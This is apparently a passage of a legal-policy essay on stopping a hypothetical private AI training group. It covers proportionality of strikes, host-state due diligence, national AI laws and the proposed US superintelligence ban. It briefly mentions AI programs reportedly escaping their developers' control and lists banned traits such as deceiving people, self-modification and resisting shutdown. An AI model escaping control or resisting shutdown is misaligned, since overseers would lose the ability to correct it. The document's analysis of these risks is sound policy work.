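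Delaying AI could also lead to deaths. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky's article, one participant put the risk of ruin at about 1 per cent and feared that restrictions would hold back life-extending medicine, leading to hundreds of millions of deaths or more. Another replied that 1 per cent of eight billion people is 80 million, enough to justify decades of safety research. The medical objection applies to a worldwide halt. Closing one forty-person project would hardly delay medicine if licensed companies carried on.

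Letting those companies carry on raises a fairness problem, because they are also private groups and have far more computing power than the warehouse. Common Dreams reported that the Sanders–Casar bill followed major security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which the companies' own programs escaped control. If the danger justifies raiding the warehouse, it justifies at least as much scrutiny of the companies. A licence could also protect established firms by requiring security measures that newcomers cannot afford. According to the online discussion, some people similarly suspected that the 2023 open letter was an attempt by companies losing the race to slow the leaders.

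One answer is a ban that applies to everyone, as Yudkowsky proposed. Sanders and Casar also aim at the largest companies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, describes their bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs". They announced it on the day OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as human-level general AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

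Supporters of licensing can also argue that a licensed company has to admit inspectors and correct faults, whereas a secret group does neither. This argument is persuasive only if anyone who meets the standard can get a licence. State B has no licensing office, so the forty people could not apply.

A ban also has to define what it forbids. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* counts a system as superintelligent if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, even if it does not exceed it. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason in November 2026, noted that the bill also bans any system with one of six warning traits, including the ability to automate AI research. The bill's sponsors had said that today's models can do that, so by their own account they would outlaw systems already in use. They might not mind, since they want to pause advanced development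 anyway. But a criminal law should let people know in advance whether they are breaking it. The bill defines the traits by whether they "could lead to" superintelligence, which a developer could not safely guess.

A FLOP limit is clearer because a developer can calculate the size of a run before starting it, but it would cover large harmless models and miss small dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad and would need refining to exclude things like spellcheckers.

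Scher and colleagues propose restricting research even though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", because they think better algorithms would otherwise eventually make ordinary computers dangerous. Their draft would forbid people to publish, teach or fund prohibited research, and would let officials interview researchers and monitor where they work. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body could immediately change which research is restricted, for up to thirty days. If national criminal law followed those changes automatically, a scientist's work could become illegal overnight.

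These powers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues admit this but think the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, might hold unrivalled power. Their comparison assumes that, without these powers, someone will build superintelligence and manage to control it. Anyone who doubts either assumption will be concerned mainly about the surveillance. Independent courts and narrow legal definitions would reduce the danger, though the draft leaves most such safeguards to each country.

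Enforcement might also do more harm than it prevents, especially if it only delays the project. The 2025 MIRI analysis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI developers can also restore a saved copy after sabotage. In the war games the MIRI author had seen, neither sabotage nor airstrikes halted AI development. Those games involved the United States and China, however, and 2,000 chips in one building would be much easier to disable. But if one of the forty kept a copy of the model elsewhere, the group could resume with other chips.

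### An illustrative calculation

Some of these disagreements are about numbers. The figures below are invented to show how the numbers interact, and are not estimates for any real project. Suppose that an airstrike kills 50 people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war that kills ten million. Its expected cost is 10,050 lives, whether or not the target was dangerous. Suppose also that the disaster would kill all eight billion people. Then:

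expected lives saved = 8 billion × *p* × *e* × (1 − *f*)

Here *p* is the probability that a genuine frontier project causes the disaster if left alone, *e* is the probability that a strike on it prevents the disaster, and *f* is the share of strikes that hit harmless sites.

| Probability of disaster (*p*) | Chance that enforcement works (*e*) | False alarms (*f*) | Expected lives saved | More than the 10,050 lost? |
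|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 20% | 32,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | 20% | 3,200 | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 20% | 6,400 | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 90% | 4,000 | No |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 90% | 800,000 | Yes |

The second, third and fourth rows each change one number from the first, and each change reverses the result. In the last row, nine strikes in ten hit harmless sites and most of the others fail, yet the calculation still comes out in favour of striking. Multiplying by eight billion makes almost any policy look worthwhile once *p* reaches 1 per cent. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, because anyone who can name a large enough disaster can win the argument with a small probability. State A would choose *p* itself, and nobody could prove its estimate wrong.

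The value of *e* is easy to overestimate, because a strike can destroy the chips without preventing the disaster. If another group or a licensed company would soon build the same system, *e* is close to zero however accurate the bombs are. The formula also counts only lives, so it leaves out any right the people in the building have not to be killed on a suspicion.

Replacing the strike with a police raid changes the result more than any adjustment to the table. If a raid by B's own officers killed one person on average and worked as well as a strike, the expected benefit would exceed the expected harm in every row.

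## What international law requires of these groups and of the states that host them

State B has no law against the warehouse project, but international law may still require it to act, depending on what it knows about the danger, what it can reasonably do and how close its ties to the group are. The forty people in the warehouse have almost no duties of their own under international law.

### Why the group has few duties of its own

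Governments make international law, mainly to regulate one another. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the standard commentary on what follows when a state breaks that law, does not cover the responsibility of anyone else.

Human rights law also places its duties on states. Treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights oblige them to respect and protect people's rights, including the right to life. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) accept that private developers have no duty under this law to guard against an AI catastrophe, but they think states must require developers to do so. The UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call on companies to avoid harming people's rights, but a company that ignores them breaks no international law. The forty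 people therefore breach no human rights treaty by training a model, however dangerous it is.

International law binds private people directly in a few situations. Anyone who commits genocide, a crime against humanity or a war crime is criminally responsible, whether or not they work for a government. Someone who used a model to plan a massacre could be guilty of such a crime, but building the model is not in itself one.

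The law of armed conflict binds organised armed groups only when they are fighting a government or one another, so it does not cover a group that is merely training a model. Article 3 of each of the 1949 Geneva Conventions forbids groups in such a conflict to murder prisoners or take hostages, for example. If a rebel army used a model to choose its targets, the rules against attacking civilians would apply to the attacks but would not restrict the model's training.

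The UN Security Council can also put a group on a sanctions list, as it did with Al-Qaida. States must then freeze the group's assets, stop its members from travelling and cut off its supply of weapons, so most of the legal duties still fall on governments. The existing lists mostly concern terrorism, particular conflicts and nuclear proliferation, and the forty would not belong on any of them.

### How courts developed the host state's duty

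When private activity in one country harms another, international courts usually examine whether the host state exercised due diligence. The first case to recognise such a duty for cross-border environmental harm was *Trail Smelter*. A privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur fumes into the US state of Washington, where they damaged crops and trees. In its 1941 award, an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible and imposed controls on the smelter. The tribunal limited the principle to serious cases with "clear and convincing evidence" of injury. The American farmers could show such injury, but state A has suffered no damage yet.

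*Corfu Channel* extended the principle beyond pollution. Nobody proved who had laid the mines that damaged British warships in 1946, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". It inferred Albania's knowledge from evidence such as the close watch Albania kept on the channel, not from its control of the waters alone. Britain also had a clear right to send its ships through. State A would likewise have to identify a right of its own that the warehouse violates, and no state has a general right to stop foreigners from training powerful models.

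In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina sued Uruguay over two mills planned for a river the countries share. The court held that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly, including against private operators. It found that Uruguay had breached a treaty by authorising the mills before giving the required notice. Argentina lost its pollution claim because it had not proved that the one working mill caused any pollution. A state can therefore breach its procedural duties even if nobody proves harm.

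The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) drew on all these cases. Eye on ESG's *ICJ Issues Opinion on State Obligations in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) notes that this advisory opinion is not legally binding and covers only the obligations of states. But the customary rules it describes do bind states. In response to some governments' argument that they were not responsible for private companies' emissions, the court said that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate those companies, whether or not the companies acted for the state. It added that a state can break the law in this way without causing damage, although another state claiming compensation would have to prove that the breach caused its loss.

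State A wants state B to act before anything goes wrong, so it matters whether B's duty is to prevent an AI disaster or to regulate and supervise dangerous work. Article 14(3) of the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) provides that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. If B's duty were simply to prevent a disaster, A could not complain of a breach until the disaster had happened. If B has a duty to regulate and supervise, it is in breach as soon as it unreasonably fails to do so. The climate opinion supports the second reading, at least for environmental harm.

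### Whether a disputed AI risk is enough

States disagree about how far due diligence extends beyond the environment. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The United States and Britain have since said that customary law does not yet contain a general duty of this kind for cyberspace. The older cases would easily cover a pathogen that escaped from an AI-assisted laboratory, because it would cause physical harm across a border, but they would be harder to apply to a model that crashed another country's stock market.

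Assuming the duty covers AI, it applies only if the harm is serious and foreseeable, the state knows or has reason to know of the danger, and the state has reasonable means of dealing with it. A pandemic or human extinction is plainly serious enough. Foreseeability is harder to establish, because experts disagree about whether AI could cause such a disaster.

A state may have a duty to prevent harm even when there is disagreement about the risk. The International Court of Justice considers probability and severity together, so a less likely harm can count if it would be very grave. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing cross-border harm expressly include a low probability of disastrous harm. The Court's climate opinion also endorsed an earlier ruling by the law of the sea tribunal that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential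 risks". Warnings from leading researchers and the heads of the companies building the systems seem to meet that description.

However, the court demanded strict diligence on climate change because the science was beyond dispute. It called the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change the best available science. Researchers have reached no comparable agreement about extinction from AI. The court did not set a minimum probability of harm, and if any probability above zero were enough, a government could invoke the duty against almost any new technology. A reasonable reading is that a disputed risk obliges a state to investigate and take modest precautions, and that stronger evidence would oblige it to do more.

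The evidence must also concern the specific project. A model trained from scratch in the warehouse would be on the scale of the leading models of 2023, which the public has used for years without a catastrophe. If the group were adapting a downloaded model that can already build cyberattacks, serious harm would be foreseeable even to people who don't believe superintelligence is possible.

Due diligence requires B to look for the scientific information it needs, so what B knows depends partly on its own efforts. The court expects more of a rich state with many experts than of a poor one, but even a poor state may not use its limited means as an excuse for undue delay. A state must use the means reasonably available to it, which normally include legislation, risk assessment and enforcement, but it does not have to guarantee success.

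### The claimed duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that the risk of extinction already obliges every state to regulate AI. They begin with the precautionary principle. A well-known version, which governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on the environment, bars them from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology contain other versions. Druzin and colleagues conclude that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and covers threats to humanity from any technology.

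One argument for requiring states to regulate frontier AI development rests on the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has said that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to license and supervise dangerous activities, including a waste tip and a reservoir near people's homes. On this argument, states must also license and inspect laboratories whose products might kill everyone. Human rights law also has courts and committees that already hear complaints from individuals, while a claim based on precaution alone might never reach a judge.

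*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) makes a similar but more cautious argument about protecting people from catastrophic AI harm. It argues that a state may, in some cases, break international law by failing to protect civilians from private killers.

The claim about precaution is the weakest part of the argument. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel, which noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general rule. In 2025 the International Court of Justice used precaution as a guide to the existing duty to prevent environmental harm, but this does not establish that precaution applies to AI. Druzin and colleagues also discuss a narrower reading, under which precaution permits governments to regulate but does not oblige them to. They would like developers to have to prove their systems safe, but concede that this reversal of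 the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice rejected such a reversal in *Pulp Mills*.

The human rights cases are more helpful, but most involved better-understood dangers. In the waste-tip case, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, experts had warned the authorities about a methane explosion two years before one killed 39 people. Complainants have often lost where the danger was less certain. In 1997 the European Court rejected a complaint from people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown a specific and imminent danger. Druzin and colleagues think that test is too narrow for threats to a whole society. They cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the UN committee considered harm from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to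 protect the islanders who complained.

People in state A would also find it harder to bring a claim against state B, because human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has accepted that a state may be responsible if it allows environmental harm to reach people abroad. The European Court took a narrower view in 2024, when it refused to hear a complaint by young people in Portugal about the emissions of 32 other countries. B's own residents may therefore have a better claim against B than people in A do, even though A is the state that is worried.

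Even if the whole argument succeeded, it would not establish what B must do about the warehouse. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work, and human rights courts allow governments a wide choice of means. A government could plausibly satisfy the duty by requiring risk assessments and inspections, without banning training above some number of FLOP.

### When the group's work becomes the state's own

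A state's responsibility would be different if the group were working for it. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out the rules for when a group's conduct is attributed to a state. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat most of these rules as customary international law.

Under Article 8, in the text published by the Centre for International Law, a group's conduct counts as the state's if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has set a high standard for control. In the 1986 *Nicaragua* case, it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It did not treat the contras' abuses as American acts, because there was no proof that the United States had controlled the operations in which they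 occurred. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct in arming and training them. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to use it for state responsibility.

A state can also become responsible for a group's conduct by adopting it afterwards. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the court held that Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect the building. The militants' conduct became Iran's own once its leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. Article 11 applies only to the extent that a state "acknowledges and adopts" the conduct, so mere approval is not enough. B would not become responsible for everything the forty had done just because a minister congratulated them on their benchmark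 scores.

| What B does | Is the group's conduct B's own? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Knows of the project and does nothing | No, though B may breach its own duty of due diligence | Climate opinion |
| Pays for chips and electricity | Not because of the money alone | *Nicaragua* |
| Makes the group part of its defence ministry | Yes | Article 4 |
| Gives the group official powers by law, such as policing computer networks | Yes, when the group uses those powers | Article 5 |
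| Orders the group to use its model against A's power grid | Yes | Article 8 |
| Takes over an attack that the group has begun, and continues it | Yes, as far as B adopts it | Article 11 |

Under Article 2, conduct attributable to B is wrongful only if it also breaches one of B's international obligations. No general rule forbids states to train AI models, so if B's defence ministry ran the warehouse, the training would be an act of B but probably still lawful. Attribution becomes important once the group does something a state may not do, such as disabling A's hospitals. Until then, A has more to gain from showing that B failed to supervise the project than that B secretly runs it.

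### State B before and after a warning

A's case against B is weak before A says anything. B knows about the warehouse, but it may have no reason to think that a building full of computers is dangerous. B can also point out that hardly any government requires permission to train a model, aside from China's ethics reviews. Current international standards help determine what diligence requires, so B would not obviously be at fault for following common practice.

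State A could strengthen its case against State B, which hosts the group, by warning it of a specific threat. Suppose one of the group's forty members gave A test results showing that the group's model could break into the control systems of power stations, along with messages about trying it on A's grid. If A passed these on, B would know of a specific threat to another state and would have to respond. A letter saying only that AI might destroy humanity would give B little information that wasn't already public.

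B could send inspectors, question the developers and ask other governments for technical help. It might also have to consult A about what it found. If B's officials had no legal power to enter the building, that would not be a defence, because a state may not use gaps in its own law to excuse a breach of international law. B could pass a new law or use an existing one, such as a law against preparing computer crimes.

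B would not have to agree with A. If competent inspectors found that the test results were fake and the model harmless, B could let the work continue. B would not be in breach merely because the inspectors later proved wrong, since the duty is to make a proper effort. But the International Court of Justice has said that the existence of a significant risk is an objective question, so B's sincere belief that there was no danger would not be enough.

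If B ignored the letter, A would have a much stronger claim. A could demand that B begin supervising the group and compensate A for any resulting damage. It could take B to the International Court of Justice only if both states had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Otherwise, A might consider countermeasures or a plea of necessity, which can excuse an unlawful act when a state faces a grave and imminent peril. A disagreement with B about AI would not be enough to justify either.

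### Computers at sea, in ungoverned territory and in orbit

The group might try to escape B's authority by moving its computers onto a large ship, whose generators can supply 3 megawatts. On the high seas, a ship is normally under the exclusive jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires that state to exercise effective control over its ships, so the flag state would take B's place as the host. Some flag states have thousands of registered ships and little capacity to inspect a data centre on one of them.

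A state's duty to prevent harm applies to activities under its jurisdiction or control, so a group's move offshore does not end it. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* notes that the court's account of this duty covers damage to areas beyond national jurisdiction as well as harm to other countries.

A ship without a flag would have no host state, but it would have less protection, because any country's warship may board it to check its status. States disagree about whether the boarding country may then seize the ship or prosecute the crew without a further connection to the ship or crew.

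A fixed platform near the coast would probably fall under the coastal state's authority. In 2000 the company HavenCo began hosting servers on Sealand, a wartime sea fort off the English coast whose occupants claim independence. No state recognises the claim, and Britain had extended its territorial sea in 1987 to include the fort.

On land, a gap in authority is most likely where a government has lost a region to rebels. If the warehouse were in such a region, B would still have to do what it could, but that might be little more than sharing information and asking for help. The rebels' conduct would not normally be attributed to B. If they later became B's government, however, Article 10 would make their earlier conduct an act of the state. A foreign state that occupied the region would have its own duties there. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for failing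 to prevent abuses by other armed groups in a part of Congo that it occupied. The developers' home countries could also pass laws binding their own citizens in the region, though it is unsettled whether due diligence requires them to.

The rules are stricter in orbit because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including private ones, which they must authorise and continually supervise. If the forty put their chips on a satellite, the responsible government would have to authorise the project, whereas the same chips in a warehouse in B need no authorisation.

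## National laws that punish or license development

If the forty people moved their warehouse to California, New York or France in December 2026, they could train the same model without committing an offence, provided they had obtained the chips legally. The frontier AI laws in those places mostly regulate what developers publish, report and sell. China's rules are stricter, and a bill before the US Congress would go much further.

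### Laws already on the books

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What triggers it | Does training alone break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force | A developer's choice to take part | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties for firms earning over $500 million a year | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of the most heavily trained models | No |
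| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Putting a model on the EU market, with extra duties from 10²⁵ FLOP | Probably not, if the group never markets the model |
| China's ethics-review measures | Issued April 2026 | Research that may pose ethical risks | Yes, if the project needed a review and had none |

Besides its voluntary scheme for early access to models, the US order instructs federal prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to commit computer crimes. Only Congress can create a federal crime, so prosecutors still have to use older statutes such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which covers breaking into computers and attempting or conspiring to do so. A group that trained a model to hack well would not be guilty of any of these offences until its members agreed on a break-in or took real steps towards one.

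California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. Smaller developers that use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model have lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. The warehouse would need four years to reach that figure from scratch. It might get there much sooner with a downloaded model, because the original training run counts towards the total. Even above the threshold, the group could lawfully continue training. New York's fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California may tighten its rules further. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September to speed up a law calling for independent oversight of AI companies.

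The European Union comes closer to regulating the training itself. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and the forty people would know that on the day they started. The Commission can also evaluate a model, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market, and it exempts research and development before that point, so a group that meant to keep its model to itself probably would not have to notify the Commission.

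In China, the penalties for skipping a required ethics review are likely to be modest. Only the national legislature can create crimes, and ministries acting alone can impose little more than warnings and limited fines.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill by Sanders and Casar would make development itself a crime. Reports differ on when they introduced it. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and the technology news site MeriTalk give 3 September, but Sanders's Senate office called the legislation "forthcoming" that day. They released the bill on 23 September, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that it had no number yet. The official text, which Reason links to, is numbered S. 5493.

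According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This is a higher bar than in the early September summary by Sanders and Casar, which included systems that matched people or could easily be modified to do so.

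A system counts as superintelligent under the bill if it meets any one part of the definition. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, argues that a narrow model able to design a pathogen might therefore qualify. That reading seems too broad, since designing a pathogen is only one step in attacking humanity. But such a model would probably be illegal anyway, because the bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic".

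The precursor traits include automating AI research, hacking into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and using it only inside a company counts as deployment. Read literally, the ban on possession would cover anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model able to build cyberattacks, a far larger group than the few companies the sponsors talk about.

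The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call adds that firms would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

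People who violated the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. For companies, the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", which Ganglani explains as dissolution by a court.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. According to Reason, Casar said in November that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, should be a priority for the new Congress and might win Republican votes. S. 5493 uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

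### Proposals that rely on testing

Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) had proposed a milder system a year earlier. Their U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. According to the legislative tracker Congress Docket, the bill applies above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar pause. Developers who broke the rules would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The programme would also study stronger options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation. The Senate sent the bill to committee and has not debated it on the floor.

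A fine of that size would worry a company with shareholders but do little to deter the warehouse group, which would run out of money within weeks and might never pay. It would also take the group four years to become subject to the bill.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause. The blocking power would work better than a fine in the warehouse case. Officials could stop a training run based on evidence about that run, and a court could punish developers for disobeying the order without deciding whether the model was superintelligent. But officials would first have to know about the run, and Amodei's plan is for the leading laboratories, which the government can already find.

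Others in Congress are considering private auditors. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office lists "independent verification organization" among the terms the draft would define. Some British legislators have pressed for an outright ban on developing superintelligence in Britain, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

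### Is 20 years comparable to nuclear law?

Sanders and Casar's 20-year maximum is lower than the minimum penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, though they describe it as similar to existing penalties for that crime.

| Offence in US law | Mental state | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in developing an atomic weapon (42 U.S.C. 2122 and 2272) | Knowing | 25 years to life |
| Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons programme (18 U.S.C. 832) | Wilful or knowing | Up to 20 years |
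| Developing a radiological weapon without authority (18 U.S.C. 832) | Not stated | Any number of years, or life |
| Building or operating a reactor without a licence (42 U.S.C. 2131 and 2272) | Wilful | Up to 10 years, or life if the aim is to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
| Breaking the ban or pause in S. 5493 | Reckless is enough | Up to 20 years |

The sponsors' figure matches the second row, which covers the offence of helping a terrorist organisation or a state that sponsors terrorism. The prosecution has to prove that link to convict someone of that offence, but would not have to prove anything comparable under S. 5493.

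The reactor offence is a better comparison for most of what the bill forbids. A reactor is dangerous but useful, and an operator who runs one without a licence breaks the law. Someone who trains a 10²⁵ FLOP model during the pause is in much the same position, yet faces twice the reactor operator's maximum sentence and could be convicted on a lower standard of fault. The nuclear statutes also distinguish people who merely lack a licence from those who intend harm, and S. 5493 could do the same.

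Nuclear law is also easier to apply. It defines an atomic weapon as a device that releases atomic energy and is mainly meant for use as a weapon, so a prosecutor can show a jury what the defendant was making. The defendant in an AI case may have built a general-purpose model that also has ordinary uses, such as preparing tax returns.

### What prosecutors would have to prove

To prove that someone broke the pause, a prosecutor would have to show that they developed a system with at least 10²⁵ operations. The evidence would be training logs, or the number of chips multiplied by how long they ran. A group might try to stay under the threshold by stopping at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, or by dividing the work between two models that it planned to merge later. The bill also penalises attempts to "circumvent" the pause, which could cover dividing the work. US banking law similarly makes it a crime to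 split up cash deposits so that the bank will not report them.

Legislators would need to decide whether training done by someone else counts toward the threshold. If it does, the warehouse group could download DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and reach the threshold after 102 days of further training. If it doesn't, the group would reach it only after the full 146 days, even though its model would by then be more capable than one trained from scratch.

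The prosecutor must also prove a mental state. According to Reason, recklessness is enough under S. 5493, but the accused must have been reckless about something specific. This is simple to prove for the pause, because anyone running 2,000 chips for five months can work out the total. For the precursor ban, the prosecutor would probably have to show that the accused consciously ignored a serious risk that the model had one of the listed traits. A developer's own test results could prove this. Someone who downloaded a popular model and never tested it would have a much better defence.

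Two US Supreme Court cases on weapons differ on what a defendant must know to be guilty. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the court held that a man with unregistered hand grenades could be guilty without knowing that they were unregistered, since nobody would be surprised to learn that possessing grenades is not innocent. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the court required prosecutors to prove that a rifle's owner knew it could fire automatically, which he denied, partly because so many Americans innocently own guns. A person who has downloaded a chatbot is closer to the rifle owner, but a group of forty people that has spent $60 million on chips will find it harder to claim it was surprised that the law regulates its work.

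A charge of attempt would let prosecutors act before a training run finished. Under the usual federal rule, attempt requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. Buying chips would probably be too ambiguous to count, but starting a run with a written plan to reach 10²⁵ FLOP should be enough. Recklessness is not normally enough for an attempt, so a group that planned a smaller model and carelessly let the run continue would be guilty only if the run reached 10²⁵ FLOP.

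Under the ban on superintelligence, a person who sincerely tried to build one on a home computer could be guilty of an attempt, because the impossibility of success is rarely a defence. The warehouse group might escape this charge, even though they are far more dangerous, because they hope to build a frontier model rather than a superintelligence.

Conspiracy law covers even more people, because members of the collective in fifteen countries need not have met, so long as they agreed to carry out the forbidden training. Federal law also usually lets prosecutors charge a conspirator with foreseeable crimes that the others commit to further the plan. But there has to be an agreement, so a programmer who fixes a fault in a public software library does not join a conspiracy just because a project that uses it turns out to be illegal.

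### Could a court strike the law down as vague?

In the United States, a criminal law is invalid if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or so loose that officials can enforce it however they like. The European Convention on Human Rights similarly requires offences to be clear enough for people to foresee what will make them liable. The pause would very likely pass both tests, because a developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will reach 10²⁵ operations.

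The precursor ban is more doubtful because it puts the phrase "could lead to" before its list of six traits. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that presented a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was.

Government lawyers would reply that a jury applying S. 5493 would be judging an actual system. In *Johnson*, the court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of most laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. This answer is reasonable if the six traits are the whole definition, because the jury would only have to decide whether the model has one of them. If the traits are only examples, jurors would have to predict where a line of research might lead, which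 researchers themselves disagree about.

Some of the traits are hard to identify even when a model is available to test. Ganglani counts automated hyperparameter search, in which software tries many training settings and keeps the best, as a weak form of self-improvement. Developers have done this for years. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lawyers could dispute whether that is a capacity to "greatly accelerate" AI research. The ability to deceive people is also a broad trait, since it includes bluffing at poker.

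Congress faced a similar problem when it banned assault weapons in 1994. The ban, which expired in 2004, listed some models by name and defined others by features such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. A dealer could see these features by looking at the gun, but an AI developer may discover a model's abilities only by testing it after training, when the offence is already complete. Lists of names can also cause problems. In *Springfield Armory v. City of Columbus* (1994), a federal appeals court struck down a city's ban on named rifles and others with "slight modifications", because gun owners could not be expected to know how the designs had developed.

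The new department could reduce the problem by publishing tests and pass marks for each trait. Developers would then know, for example, that a model becomes illegal if it breaks into a set number of test networks without help. The Supreme Court has allowed officials to fill in the details of a criminal law this way. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it upheld the Attorney General's power to add drugs to the banned list temporarily, because Congress had limited that power. But developers would need guidance from the first day of the ban, when the department would not yet exist.

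### Does training a model count as free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects some computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician challenged a rule that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program online. A federal appeals court held that the source code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the dispute ended without a final ruling. Another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected, but said judges should take account of what the code does as well as what it expresses.

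That distinction helped the government in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did to DVDs.

A training run is even further from ordinary speech, because the chips perform calculations from which nobody outside learns anything. A defendant could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court described the creation of information as speech, and argue that a model is a body of information. A court would still probably uphold a limit on training if it served an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdened no more speech than necessary. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP applies regardless of what opinions the model might express. Developers could still object that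 the limit also covers harmless models, and that objection would grow stronger the longer the pause lasted.

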